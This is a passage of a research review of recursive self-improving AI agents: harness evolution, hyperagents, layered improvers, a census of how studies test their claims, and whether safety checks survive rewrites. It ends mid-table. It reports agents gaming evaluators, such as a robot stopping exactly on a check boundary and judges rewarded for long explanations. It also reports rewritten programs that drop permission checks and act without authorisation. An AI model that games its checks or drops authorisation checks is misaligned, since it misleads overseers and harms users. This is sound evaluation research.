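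The HGM's developers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true clade metaproductivity would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. No one can know it, because it depends on descendants that don't exist yet. A new agent has no descendants, so the HGM can base its estimate on little except the agent's own score. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a score of 56.7% for the HGM on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The HGM used a different model from the DGM, so the two scores don't show which search method is better.

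Both systems still rely on a fixed evaluator. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that such an evaluator can be gamed and that its benchmarks can become too easy. The system it proposes also searches for better evaluators, but adopts one only after checking it against known correct answers.

### Rewriting the harness or trying again

These searches make thousands of attempts at benchmark tasks. A developer could instead use the same computing power to give an unmodified agent several attempts at each task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the HGM's developers, compared the two options in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They tested Agentic Harness Engineering, another method that rewrites a harness in response to feedback.

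The experiments used three models and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each method except the single-attempt method could make up to five attempts per task. The scores are averages across the models.

| Method | No tests available | Tests available |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 76.9% |
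| One harness evolved across all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Harness revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

Independent attempts did best on average in both conditions. The last column favors them, because they could submit any answer that had passed the task's tests. Someone fixing a new bug would seldom have such tests, but a better harness would still be useful.

A third experiment avoided this problem. Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after. A small gain might not show up on 34 tasks, but this result is still the strongest evidence against the claim that such searches find generally better harnesses.

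The DGM's evaluation has the same gap, since Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with repeated attempts by the original agent. They estimate that testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $350. At that rate, $22,000 would pay for about 60 attempts at each task. The best agent also makes more attempts itself, by writing several patches and choosing among them.

However, the DGM improved on Polyglot after evolving on SWE-bench, which is the kind of transfer that Wang and colleagues failed to find. Its original agent also had much more room to improve, since it started at 20%, compared with 68%. The transfer result is also weakened because the better agents generally cost more to run, and the comparison did not give the original agent the same budget per task.

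The March 2026 revision of the DGM paper anticipates part of this criticism. Zhang and colleagues accept that stronger models may make some harness engineering unnecessary on current coding benchmarks, but they argue that advanced tools, external memory and parallel workflows will still be essential for more complex work.

Wang and colleagues found some support for this in long games, where agents have to work out unfamiliar rules. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, letting the agent revise its harness during play raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2, with the same limit on actions. Scores rose less on strategy and simulation games, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. The agents adapted each harness to a single game, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether a harness helped in other games.

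## Hyperagents and Meta^n: rewriting the procedure that does the rewriting

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a fixed diagnosis step that its developers designed for coding chose what each rewrite would change. This suits a coding agent, because editing an agent is itself a coding task, but it doesn't suit other kinds of work. *Hyperagents* gives the example of an agent that gets better at writing poetry but may be no better at editing its own code.

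Language-model agents also tend to keep the method they start with. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, described a study in which agents trained other models. Over 1,338 attempts, the agents raised average benchmark scores from 10.4% to 23.0%, but they tried a different training strategy in only about 2% of cases. Memory and extra skills improved their scores but didn't make them change strategy when they needed to. Human advice affected their first choice of strategy, but they then went back to small adjustments.

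### One program for the task and the edits

Jenny Zhang, the first author of the DGM paper, also led the work on Hyperagents. A hyperagent is a single editable program with two parts. The *task agent* does the work, such as reviewing a paper. The *meta agent* edits the whole program, including its own code. If a separate agent edited the meta agent instead, that new agent would be fixed, and however many more were added, the last one would still be fixed.

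The starting program was simple. Its task agent made one call to a language model and returned the response. Its meta agent could run shell commands and edit files, and was instructed to modify any part of the codebase. The meta agent could also read the results of earlier agents and see how many iterations remained.

The code below shows how three systems produce a new agent.

```python
# Fixed improver: the original agent makes every edit
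child = original.modify(parent, archive)

# Darwin Gödel Machine: a fixed step chooses the edit, and the parent makes it
child = parent.modify(parent, fixed_diagnosis(parent))

# Hyperagents: the parent chooses and makes the edit, using code it can rewrite
child = parent.modify(parent, archive)
```

Hyperagents keeps the DGM's archive and favours parents with high scores and few children. It compares each score with the average score of the three best agents so far, instead of the DGM's fixed midpoint of 50%, so the standard rises as the agents improve.

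In the main experiments, the researchers fixed the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of iterations and the rule for choosing parents. They did this to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation and to keep the runs comparable. They also hid the test tasks from the agents, but acknowledged that an agent could still game the training scores. In a preliminary experiment, they let hyperagents change the rule for choosing parents as well.

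### Coding, paper review and robot rewards

The researchers ran each method five times and reported the median. On Polyglot, the programming benchmark, Hyperagents rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50-task subset and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The DGM had reached 38.0% on the subset and 30.7% on the full benchmark. An editable meta agent therefore gave no advantage in coding, although Hyperagents came close to the DGM without a diagnosis step written for coding.

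The other experiments combined two tasks in each run of 100 iterations. In paper review, agents predicted whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. In robotics, they wrote reward functions, the formulas used to score a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward and were tested on writing one that would get the robot's torso as high as possible.

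| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71.0% | 0.372 |
| Original meta agent makes every edit | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without the archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| DGM as designed for coding | 0% | 0 |
| DGM with a diagnosis step customised by hand | 59.0% | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the improvement, because the starting agent returned its answers in the wrong format and the evaluator counted them all as wrong. Random guesses in the right format would score about 50%, so the gain in judging papers is probably closer to 20 points than to 71. A reviewing agent that other researchers had written by hand scored 63.0%.

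The third row, the fixed-improver comparison, is good evidence that changes to the meta agent contributed to the gains. The difference was statistically significant for both tasks. But the original meta agent is easy to beat, since in a typical run it didn't even fix the answer format.

The DGM with a customised diagnosis step is a stronger baseline. Hyperagents had a higher median on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. The reward functions from Hyperagents almost always made the robot jump, while those from the customised DGM often left it standing tall. The results suggest that a self-editing improver can replace some of the work that engineers would otherwise do for each new subject, but they don't show that it outperforms the engineers.

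### Moving the meta agent to mathematics grading

An improver that has become better in general should also help with unfamiliar tasks. To test this, the researchers held out the task of grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The agent reads a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines, then chooses one of four grades. Its score is how often its grades match those of human experts.

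The researchers measured a meta agent's ability to improve other agents with a quantity called imp@k:

imp@k = test score of the best of k new task agents − test score of the starting task agent.

The best new agent was chosen on separate validation tasks. The meta agent stayed fixed while it produced the new agents, so imp@k measures how well it improves a task agent and excludes any later improvement to the meta agent itself. The experiments used k = 50 and hyperagents from the earlier runs on paper review and robotics.

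| Part carried over from the earlier runs | imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Agents from the customised DGM had an imp@50 of 0 on the same test. The paper's best evidence is the comparison between the first and third rows, because both started from the same task agent and only the meta agent differed. Some of the gain again came from fixing the answer format, since random guessing among four grades would score about 25%. The researchers also chose the hyperagents whose descendants had improved most, so the result describes good meta agents, not average ones. Each meta agent got the same number of iterations, but a more elaborate one might use more computing power per iteration.

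The advantage was much smaller in longer runs. After 200 iterations in which hyperagents could again edit themselves, those that started from a transferred hyperagent reached 64.0% and those that started from scratch reached 61.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A transferred meta agent that stayed fixed had already reached 63.0% after 50 iterations, so further self-editing and four times as many iterations added about one point.

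*Hyperagents* interprets the longer runs as a sign that improvements can accumulate from one run to the next, and notes that gains become harder as scores rise. That is possible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for transfer. Zhou and colleagues count a gain as recursive only if successive inherited revisions improve later adaptation, but the transfer experiment compared the original meta agent with much later ones and didn't test the versions in between. *Hyperagents* also acknowledges that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

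### Tools that nobody requested

Some hyperagents wrote tools to help with their own improvement, although their instructions didn't mention such tools. One was a performance tracker that recorded each generation's score. It calculated the trend by subtracting the average of an earlier group of five scores from the average of the latest five. If the earlier average were 57% and the latest 61%, the trend would be +4 percentage points.

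Another was a persistent memory for explanations and plans. In one run, the hyperagent noted in this memory that generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review, with 63%, but too harsh because it accepted only 25% of papers. Generation 64 was more balanced and scored 61%. A later edit overcorrected, and generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and scored 52%. The hyperagent recorded the mistake, then wrote a new prompt with explicit reasons for rejection and a rule to reject borderline papers.

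These tools are part of the improver because they affect how a hyperagent chooses its next edit. They would also help with almost any task, so they plausibly explain the transfer to mathematics grading. But the researchers based this explanation on reading the code and logs. Removing the memory or the tracker and measuring imp@50 again would show how much each contributed.

### Meta^n's growing stack

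*Meta^n*, a system that Zae Myung Kim and colleagues published in August 2026, has an improver that never changes. They call it the *meta-operation*, Ω, and apply it repeatedly to its own output. Envisioning's *Meta^n (Recursive Self-Improvement through Emergent Depth)* (2026), a summary by a technology research institute, describes the process. It can be written as

Lₖ₊₁ = Ω(Sₖ, Rₖ).

Sₖ is the current stack of programs, Rₖ is the record of its attempts at tasks, and Lₖ₊₁ is the new layer. Each layer contains a strategy that runs before the programs below it and a library of functions that those programs can call. Adding the layer to Sₖ gives the next stack, Sₖ₊₁. The search stops when adding layers no longer improves the score on validation tasks. An archive lets the system explore several stacks.

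A coding agent's first layer might add a rule to reproduce each bug before editing code, along with a function that finds the relevant tests. After reading where this failed, Ω might write a second layer that handles crashes and slow programs differently. Kim and colleagues found that layers took on distinct roles without being instructed to. Some planned strategy, some collected algorithms, and some directed tasks to suitable methods.

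A stack with five layers has a stacked depth of five but an editable depth of one. The system can add to the code that performs tasks, but no layer can rewrite Ω. Envisioning presents the design as a way around a limit on self-editing systems, which must leave part of their editing machinery unchanged to remain stable. This supposedly restricts them to a meta-depth of about two. Meta^n is more restrictive, since it leaves all of Ω unchanged. Its number of layers therefore can't be compared with the meta-depth of a hyperagent, which can rewrite the code that will make its next edit.

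*Meta^n* reports better results than earlier self-improving agents on all eight families of benchmarks, using two language models. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to resist memorised skills, it was the only method to score above zero, although its score could still be very low. Gödel Agent and OpenEvolve, a program that evolves code, both scored zero.

Ablation experiments, which remove parts of a system to see what each contributes, showed that most of the gain from recursion came from the information each layer passed to the next. In *What to Preserve in Recursive Computation*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only which records of past attempts Meta^n kept for later rounds. With GPT-5.5, the average score on a held-out planning task rose from 46.0 to 49.4. This is consistent with the ablation results but is only modest support, because it came from a single search.

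If the information matters most, a simpler system that gave a model the same records might get much of the benefit without the layers. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on another agent design, describes Meta^n and then the comparison by Wang, Zhu and colleagues between rewriting a harness and simply trying again. That kind of comparison would test the layers better than a comparison with other self-improving agents.

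### MetaRSI's three levels

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, built a system called MetaRSI with three levels of improvement:

1. **Operators** change the system. One creates training data, one edits the harness and one trains the model.
2. **A scheduler** decides which operator to run next. It can also have an operator's instructions for diagnosing failures and proposing changes rewritten.
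3. **A meta agent** revises the scheduler's instructions after each *term*, a complete sequence of improvements that ends with a decision to release or reject the result.

This gives MetaRSI an editable meta-depth of 3. Nothing revises the meta agent, and no level can change the evaluator, the held-out tasks or the rule for releasing a new version.

The scheduler must also follow ordering rules. For example, after editing the harness, it must collect new data before training the model, because the existing training data describes how the system behaved before the edit. The model being improved plays every role that requires a model, so the gains cannot come from a stronger model.

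Tan and colleagues describe the system as self-reinforcing, with capability "compounding across rounds". A higher final score alone would not show this, because a system's score can rise for many rounds while its improver stays the same. A swap test would check it more directly by continuing one system twice on the same budget, once with the original scheduler and once with the rewritten one.

Even then, a small lead for the rewritten scheduler might be due to chance. On a test with 500 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of questions alone. Testing both systems on the same questions would remove some of that uncertainty, but training and search also involve chance. A general claim would therefore need many such comparisons from different starting systems.

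The paper's experiments cover only programming and science questions with fixed answers, although its subtitle says "Every Domain". Its count of existing improvement loops shows why it is difficult to extend them to other domains, since 53 of the 55 relied on automatic tests, simulations or the reproduction of a reported result. MetaRSI can create training questions without an answer key by having the model solve each question again without seeing its first answer. It keeps the question only if the answers agree. This catches careless errors, but if the model makes the same mistake both times, the mistake goes into the training data.

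### A limit that depth cannot remove

By Lu's relative-computability theorem, adding any finite number of editable levels does not let these systems solve a problem that no program with the same information could solve.

*From Grind to Grasp* points out that a changing improvement procedure can be stored as code and run by one fixed program, called an interpreter. The interpreter can carry out every rewrite in turn and then run the final version, so it can solve any problem that the final version solves. For example, no program can correctly decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop, so a coding agent cannot gain that ability by rewriting itself, however many levels it can edit.

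This is a weak limit in practice. A benchmark has a finite number of questions, so even a program that was just a table of correct answers could get a perfect score without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also doesn't limit speed. Checking every possible selection from 60 items takes about 10¹⁸ steps, while a better method might take a few thousand. A self-improving system that found such methods could become far more useful, or more dangerous, without solving any problem that was impossible in principle.

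### The value of another level and the cost of a bad edit

Letting a system rewrite its own improvement procedure has helped most when the original procedure was poor. In Hyperagents, it made a large difference for a meta agent with a one-line instruction, but the results were not significantly different from those of a system with a diagnosis step that people had adapted to the task.

*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more developed improver. It frequently revises the written skills that an agent uses for tasks, and less often revises the "meta-skill" that guides those revisions. The paper reported gains of 23.5, 16.1 and 1.9 percentage points over the model alone on three benchmarks, but those figures include the benefit of ordinary skills. The system also did better than versions that revised skills at only one level, and this narrower comparison is the relevant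 one for judging the benefit of the second level.

Another editable level also makes mistakes harder to contain. If a coding agent's prompt tells it to skip slow tests, its patches will be worse until someone corrects the prompt. But suppose the script that edits the agent each night starts counting timed-out tests as passes. Every edit it proposes may then depend on false results, and engineers who discover the fault after 30 nights have to check all of those edits as well as correct the script. A fault in the routine that revises the script could affect many versions of the script, each of which could have made its own edits.

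An improver can also change something its designers did not expect it to change. *MetaShare* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents received a list of kinds of change to try. One agent added a router that chose a language model for each task, and the router moved the programming tasks from o3-mini to GPT-4o-mini. Any later change in the score could therefore have come from the new model as well as the new code. A rule against changing a model's weights would not have prevented this, because the router only changed which model was called.

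Separate decisions at each level can reduce the damage. *RSIFlow* (2026) describes a system that decides separately whether to accept a change to the task system and whether to revise the improvement procedure. It can therefore keep a good patch without making the method that produced it the new standard. MetaRSI compares each rewrite of an operator's instructions with the changes declared in advance, and rejects the rewrite if they don't match. This catches undeclared edits, but a declared edit can still be bad.

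Bad edits are easiest to undo in Meta^n, because its layers do not alter the programs below them. Engineers can restore the earlier stack by removing a faulty layer and any layers above it. A hyperagent mixes its edits in one program, so its developers may have to return to an ancestor in the archive and lose every good edit made since.

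## A census of 114 studies: has the improver itself become better?

In October 2026 Chen, Zhu and Zheng published a census of 114 studies of self-improving systems, recording what each one claimed and what it tested. Of the 90 studies that call their own system recursively self-improving, 26 claim that the improver itself became better. Only 4 of those ran a swap test comparing an earlier improver with a later one on equal budgets.

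### Five claims and the evidence for each

Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish product claims, which are about the final system, from four kinds of process claim, which are about how the system improves. All five kinds need an independent audit.

| Claim | Meaning for the coding agent | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The final agent fixes more bugs than the first one | Both agents tested on unused tasks, with an independent grader and equal budgets |
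| Accumulation | The agent keeps getting better from round to round | An audit of the version kept at each round, always on the same tasks |
| Repeatability | Starting again from the same agent would also produce a gain | Two or more full reruns, each with an audit |
| Improver gain | The current nightly script produces better agents than the original script | A swap test |
| Compounding | The advantage of each new script over the last keeps growing | Repeated swap tests, with the total cost |

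A system can satisfy the first three claims with an improver that never changes, and many useful systems do. Conversely, if the coding agent already fixes nearly every bug it sees, its score will stop rising even if the nightly script is still getting better. Evidence for one claim therefore doesn't establish another, and researchers need evidence only for the claims they make.

### How the census worked

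On 17 October 2026, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173, of which 106 had appeared since 1 September. They kept a paper if its authors had run an improvement loop, reported the outcome and claimed an improvement. They also counted loops that failed. This left 114 studies, including 24 that used recursive self-improvement only as motivation, for example by calling their work a step towards it.

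An AI assistant read each paper and answered 30 questions about it, such as how many times the researchers had run the loop, citing the supporting passage for each answer. To check the assistant, a person answered the same questions for a random sample of 30 studies without seeing its answers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 answers. A third reader, who didn't know which answer came from whom, sided with the person on 174 of them. Assuming the answers they agreed on were right, the assistant was wrong on about 19% of the 900.

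Chen, Zhu and Zheng used the third reader's decisions for the sample. They clarified their rules and, again with AI assistance, recoded the disputed items in the other studies. A separate human coder assessed every comparison between improvers without seeing the earlier codes. Nobody individually checked the remaining codes for the 85 eligible studies outside the sample.

Some items were much harder to code than others. The assistant and the first human coder agreed 97% of the time on whether a study had audited at least two reruns, but only 67% of the time on whether its evaluation tasks had played no part in selection. On the second question, the assistant tended to give studies too much credit.

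### What the studies tested

These figures cover the 90 studies that call their own system RSI.

| What the study reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Some product evaluation beyond the development tasks | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Audits at several rounds, if the study claims accumulation | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| Comparison with a non-recursive method on the same budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
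| At least two audited reruns of the whole loop | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Swap test on a matched budget, if the study claims a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

The 60% figure for unused tasks is probably too high. Of the 22 RSI studies in the human-coded sample, 45% met that standard and 14% audited at least two reruns. The sample is small, but it supports the finding that researchers test the product of self-improvement far more often than they repeat the process.

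Of the 27 studies with only partly separate evaluation, 14 also used the evaluation tasks to make a choice, such as which version to report. Another 5 kept only some of the tasks separate, and 8 didn't explain how separate the tasks were.

Cost helps explain the shortage of reruns. Two more runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) on SWE-bench would have cost about $44,000. Accumulation costs less to check, because researchers can audit the versions that a single run has already produced. ECG-RSI, a system for interpreting electrocardiograms, shows why this is useful. Over three rounds, its error rate on the data that guided its changes fell from 39.63% to 21.33%. That drop alone would not have shown how quickly the gains on seven outside benchmarks were shrinking, from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38, with three of the benchmarks getting worse in the last round.

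The census records what papers report, so a missing control does not mean that a study failed it. Some of the 70 studies without two audited reruns may describe gains that would repeat, and some researchers may have run controls they did not report. Chen, Zhu and Zheng do not conclude that current loops fail to improve systems.

Searching by label also left out similar systems whose authors don't use the phrase, such as the DGM. As a check, Chen, Zhu and Zheng applied the same questions to 20 well-known works that another survey had selected. Five of the 20 had at least two audited reruns. Eight claimed a better improver, and only STOP, which is also in the census, included a swap test on a matched budget. The pattern is similar, but a hand-picked set can't show how common these tests are across the field. The count of 4 in 26 is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for that share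 runs from 6% to 34%.

### Ninety-nine useless proposals

Luck alone can produce a rising score. Suppose the nightly script proposes 99 edits to the coding agent, and none of them improves or worsens its performance. Each edited agent takes a test, and the gate adopts it if it scores higher than the current one.

The first edit has a probability of 1/2 of beating the original agent by luck. For the gate to adopt the second edit, its score must be the highest of three, which has a probability of 1/3. In general, edit number *i* must have the highest of *i* + 1 scores, so its probability is 1/(*i* + 1). The expected number of adoptions is

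1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

The final agent has the highest of 100 scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of 100 is on average 2.51 standard errors above the true value, while the original agent's score is on average correct. With 200 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, one standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5/200) ≈ 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points.

The agent therefore appears to improve by about 8.9 points after about four "successful" self-modifications, without getting any better. An audit on new tasks would show an average gain of zero.

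This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. When every version attempts the same 200 tasks, the errors are partly shared, because an unusually easy set raises all the scores. The false gain is then usually smaller. If the errors were entirely shared, every version would get the same score and none would pass the gate.

The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the DGM. If 80 useless proposals were each tested on 60 tasks with a true success rate of 20%, the best would appear to gain about 13 points by luck. The DGM's best score on SWE-bench rose by 30 points, so such luck is unlikely to explain the whole rise, though it could explain some of it.

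Selection can also favour agents that are particularly suited to the development tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine, another self-improving coding agent, raised its score from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its evolution. The resulting harness gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks. For comparison, the developers also evolved a harness with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search method, and that harness lost 3.4 points on one of those two benchmarks.

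Researchers can measure the false gain directly by running the same loop with shuffled feedback, and 17 of the 90 studies included a control of this general kind. They can reduce it by testing a candidate several times before adopting it, or by requiring its improvement to exceed the noise. Seventeen studies used such a rule. REUSE, a stricter rule, also limits the errors that build up when a loop keeps using the same test set.

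### Graders with a shared bias

New tasks deal with the luck of selection, but the audit can still be wrong if its grader makes the same mistakes as the judge that guided development. Let *u* be an agent's real quality, *b* the judge's bias in its favour, and λ a measure of how much the audit grader shares that bias. Leaving out random noise,

development score = *u* + *b*

audit score = *u* + λ*b*.

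If *b* rises during the run, the audit overstates the real gain by λ times the rise. Suppose the coding agent explains its patches, and a language-model judge scores longer explanations higher. Over 20 rounds the explanations grow, and the bias adds 10 points to the development score. If researchers use the same judge for the audit, λ is 1 and the audited gain is 10 points too high. A different judge with λ = 0.6 would still overstate the gain by 6 points. Adding tasks wouldn't help, because the bias affects all of them.

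Using a judge from another company may not be enough to catch wrong answers. In a self-play experiment by Chenyu Zhou that Chen, Zhu and Zheng discuss, the share of a model's answers that its own judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families and a strict panel of three judges also accepted many of the wrong answers.

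Estimating λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's, such as tests that run the code or a fixed set of correct answers. Most of the 65 studies in fields with checkable answers had such a reference. Of the other 25 studies, which included open-ended outputs, 15 combined different kinds of grader, four relied on a model judge, only one relied on human raters alone, and five had no audit.

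But an automatic check can itself be faulty. Jiaming Wang ran a robot through 123 rounds of learning new skills, and the loop accepted changes that passed repeated trials. The robot never completed its target task. The check for whether it had reached an object used a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on that boundary.

If a loop also changes its own evaluator, scores from different rounds may no longer be on the same scale. Fourteen of the studies described such a loop, and eight of those reported no fixed outside reference for the changes. The Red Queen Gödel Machine checks each new evaluator against known answers, but the panel that scored its proofs included the system's own evolved grader. Without that grader, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and a human-engineered one 4.08, so the evolved prover's apparent lead disappeared.

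### A better improver or an easier starting point

Even with a perfect audit, it is hard to tell whether the improver has become better, because the nightly script and the agent it edits both change during a run. The researchers see the original script work on the original agent and the later script on the later agent, but never the later script on the original agent.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate this with two agents, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver would add 0.1 to A's score or 0.8 to B's, because B is easier to improve.

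| | Earlier improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | 0.1 (observed) | 0.1 (not observed) |
| Starting from B | 0.8 (not observed) | 0.8 (observed) |

Each row shows that the two improvers are equally good, but someone who sees only the run would find that the later one added 0.7 more than the earlier one. Comparing agents with the same score doesn't prevent this mistake, because A and B both start at zero. Rerunning the loop doesn't prevent it either if each rerun fills the same two cells. The opposite mistake can happen when a better improver adds less because its agent has little room left to improve.

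A swap test fills in the missing cells by having both improvers work on the same agent. In the example, starting from A would give 0.1 for each improver, so the apparent advantage would disappear.

The proof assumes that the agent's state completely determines which improver works on it. In a real loop, chance might occasionally pair the same agent with two different improvers, which would supply some of the missing information. The proof also assumes that researchers can detach the improver and use it elsewhere. When an agent is its own improver, they can approximate this by having an early and a late version each edit a copy of the same third agent.

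Seven of the 26 studies that claim a better improver instead compared a run in which the improver evolved with one in which it was frozen. The DGM's developers froze it by having the original agent make every edit. This shows whether letting the improver change improves results over a whole run, but it doesn't compare two improvers directly, because the runs soon reach different agents.

Three more of the 26 studies started two improvers from the same point but didn't report equal budgets. Nine made other comparisons, such as freezing an evaluator or testing against a different method, and three reported no comparison.

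### Results of the existing swap tests

The four studies with a matched swap test are STOP, MetaRSI, Sivia and MASS. MetaRSI, Sivia and MASS found that the later improver did better. In MetaRSI, for example, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original one added 4.9. STOP's rewritten improvers helped with GPT-4 but not with the two weaker models.

These results show that an improver can get better, at least for one or two rounds, but not how often this happens. One reason is that researchers may be more likely to report comparisons they win. The proposed system came out ahead in 22 of the 23 studies that compared improvers in some way.

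MASS also shows why a swap test needs a reliable grader. It uses one model as the agent, the evaluator and the optimiser. Its scores from model judges rose, but its scores on two benchmarks with executable tests fell, from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1.

AIDE² is a system that searches for better AI research agents. Its developers did not claim that it had produced a better improver, but they tested whether it had. They compared an agent that the system had discovered with one that people had engineered, running each three times as the improver from the same starting point. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the developers called the result inconclusive.

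Whether a comparison counts can depend on what the later improver brings with it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng disqualified SwarmRSI, a group of cooperating research agents, because its inherited research notes included parts of solutions that carried over to the new tasks. They also disqualified the transfer experiment in Hyperagents, saying that the task agent moved with the meta agent. That is true of one version of the experiment, but in the version that moved only the meta agent, both sides began with the same task agent, which is much closer to a swap test. The decision doesn't affect the 4 of 26, because Hyperagents was one of the 20 works in the comparison set.

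### Matching the two sides

A swap test is only as good as its matching. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* recommends the following conditions:

- Both improvers start with the same task agent, the same rules for learning and the same stored memory.
- Neither improver changes during the test.
- Both receive the same sequence of tasks, the same permissions and the same budget.
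- The researchers evaluate the resulting agents on the same final tasks.

When a new improver works only with a new memory or interface, the survey recommends testing them together as one package. If the coding agent's new script wins with 30 nights of accumulated notes, the result supports the script and notes together, and the script alone might be no better than the old one.

The survey treats cost as a separate question. A matched test shows which improver does more with a given budget, but the new one may have been expensive to find. If the search for it cost $10,000 and each later run saves $500 compared with the old improver, it takes 20 runs to recover the cost of the search. Evo² is a system that trains a model to propose edits to a harness. Its developers isolated the effect of training by comparing the trained and untrained versions of that model with the same starting harnesses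 and search procedure, but their cost comparison left out the cost of the training.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* asks a narrower question about where the gain came from. A later improver might win a swap test because a programmer fixed it between rounds, which would not be self-improvement. The paper therefore compares one improver with and without the knowledge that it gained from earlier repairs. Let K₀ be its knowledge before those repairs and K₁ its knowledge afterwards. Each version studies the same new failures and produces a training procedure, which the researchers apply to identical learners. The first condition for recursion is

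result with K₁ > result with K₀.

The second condition applies the same comparison to the improver's next revision of itself. The revision must also outperform the improver that made it. Suppose learners reach 60% with the current improver, 66% after a revision made with K₁, and 65% after a revision made with K₀. The revision made with K₁ passes if the differences are larger than the noise, but the acquired knowledge accounts for only one of the six points gained. An improver that copied itself would fail, because its successor would also reach 60%.

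Experimenters can fairly easily withhold knowledge stored in a file of notes or a prompt. They can't just remove a file when the knowledge is in a model's weights, and the paper leaves them to design that control for each case.

The paper also separates three levels of support for each condition. A system may have only a mechanism for changing its improver, a promising result without the right control, or a controlled result. No study of a physical system in the review has yet isolated a gain due to recursion. Robots face a practical obstacle because an improver learns from a history of earlier revisions, and each entry in that history requires at least one round of learning with physical trials.

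## Whether safe behaviour survives repeated rewrites

A self-improving agent can get better at its task while losing a safety check that nobody tests. Suppose the coding agent checks that it has permission before deleting each file. The nightly script proposes checking once and remembering the answer, which is faster and passes every test. If the owner later withdraws permission, the agent may keep deleting files, and an audit of how many bugs it fixes would not reveal the problem.

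### Programs that must ask permission

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with small programs that carry out protected actions. The research group is different from the one that developed the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). In the paper's four settings, programs read data in a user's session, write files inside a permitted folder, use a tool that needs approval, or act with a simulated user's consent. Checking permission uses resources. In the consent setting, asking the user uses 12 units and acting uses 1, so a program that asks every time is safe but inefficient.

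A language model, the *editor*, rewrites the program to lower its running cost or, in some runs, to make the code clearer. Its instructions require it to preserve all the authorisation rules. The editor never changes, so these experiments have a fixed improver. In each generation, the editor writes two new versions, and the system chooses the next program from those and the current one, preferring versions that pass the tests.

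Each test is a stream of events that mixes requests to act with changes such as a user withdrawing consent. The environment keeps its own record of every protected action, so a program can't hide one by leaving it out of its output. Zhang and colleagues call a program *safe* if it takes no unauthorised action and *fully correct* if it also completes all the permitted work, so a program that refuses everything is safe but not fully correct.

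### How failures entered and stayed

In the main study, the gate used only half of the test categories for the first three generations and all of them afterwards. When the editor was working to cut running cost, 61 of the 72 consent programs became unsafe at some point, and 48 were still unsafe after 12 generations. In the other three settings, 17 of 216 ended unsafe. All but one of the 61 changes from safe to unsafe came with a cut in running cost. But 30 of 72 consent programs also ended unsafe when the editor was told to make the code clearer, so cost was not the only cause.

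Better tests detected these failures but didn't always end them, because the system kept running the current version if it and both new versions failed. In a follow-up study, this left an unsafe program running in 346 generations after full testing began. Qwen3 Coder was the editor in 345 of them, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen with other editors.

Another experiment applied the full tests from the start and changed the rules after four generations. In one variant, permission could depend on a grant further up a chain, and revoking that grant did not change the local version number that optimised programs checked. Of 24 programs optimised by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 were unsafe under the new rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to leave permitted work undone. Qwen3 Coder's programs remained correct, as did the original programs, which checked permission on every request.

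An archive can make this kind of failure last. Zhang and colleagues ran 48 histories using parts of existing search systems, including the DGM's own functions for choosing parents and updating its archive. When the system selected programs by the scores recorded before the rules changed, 22 histories kept an unsafe program through 100 edits, even though each of their archives contained a correct alternative. In one history, a faulty program from iteration 3 stayed in first place because of its old score of 0.108. It would have scored zero under the new rules, and correct programs from iterations 9 and 13 were available.

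### What restored safe behaviour

Four changes to the procedure helped. Each row below comes from a separate comparison.

| Change | Without it | With it |
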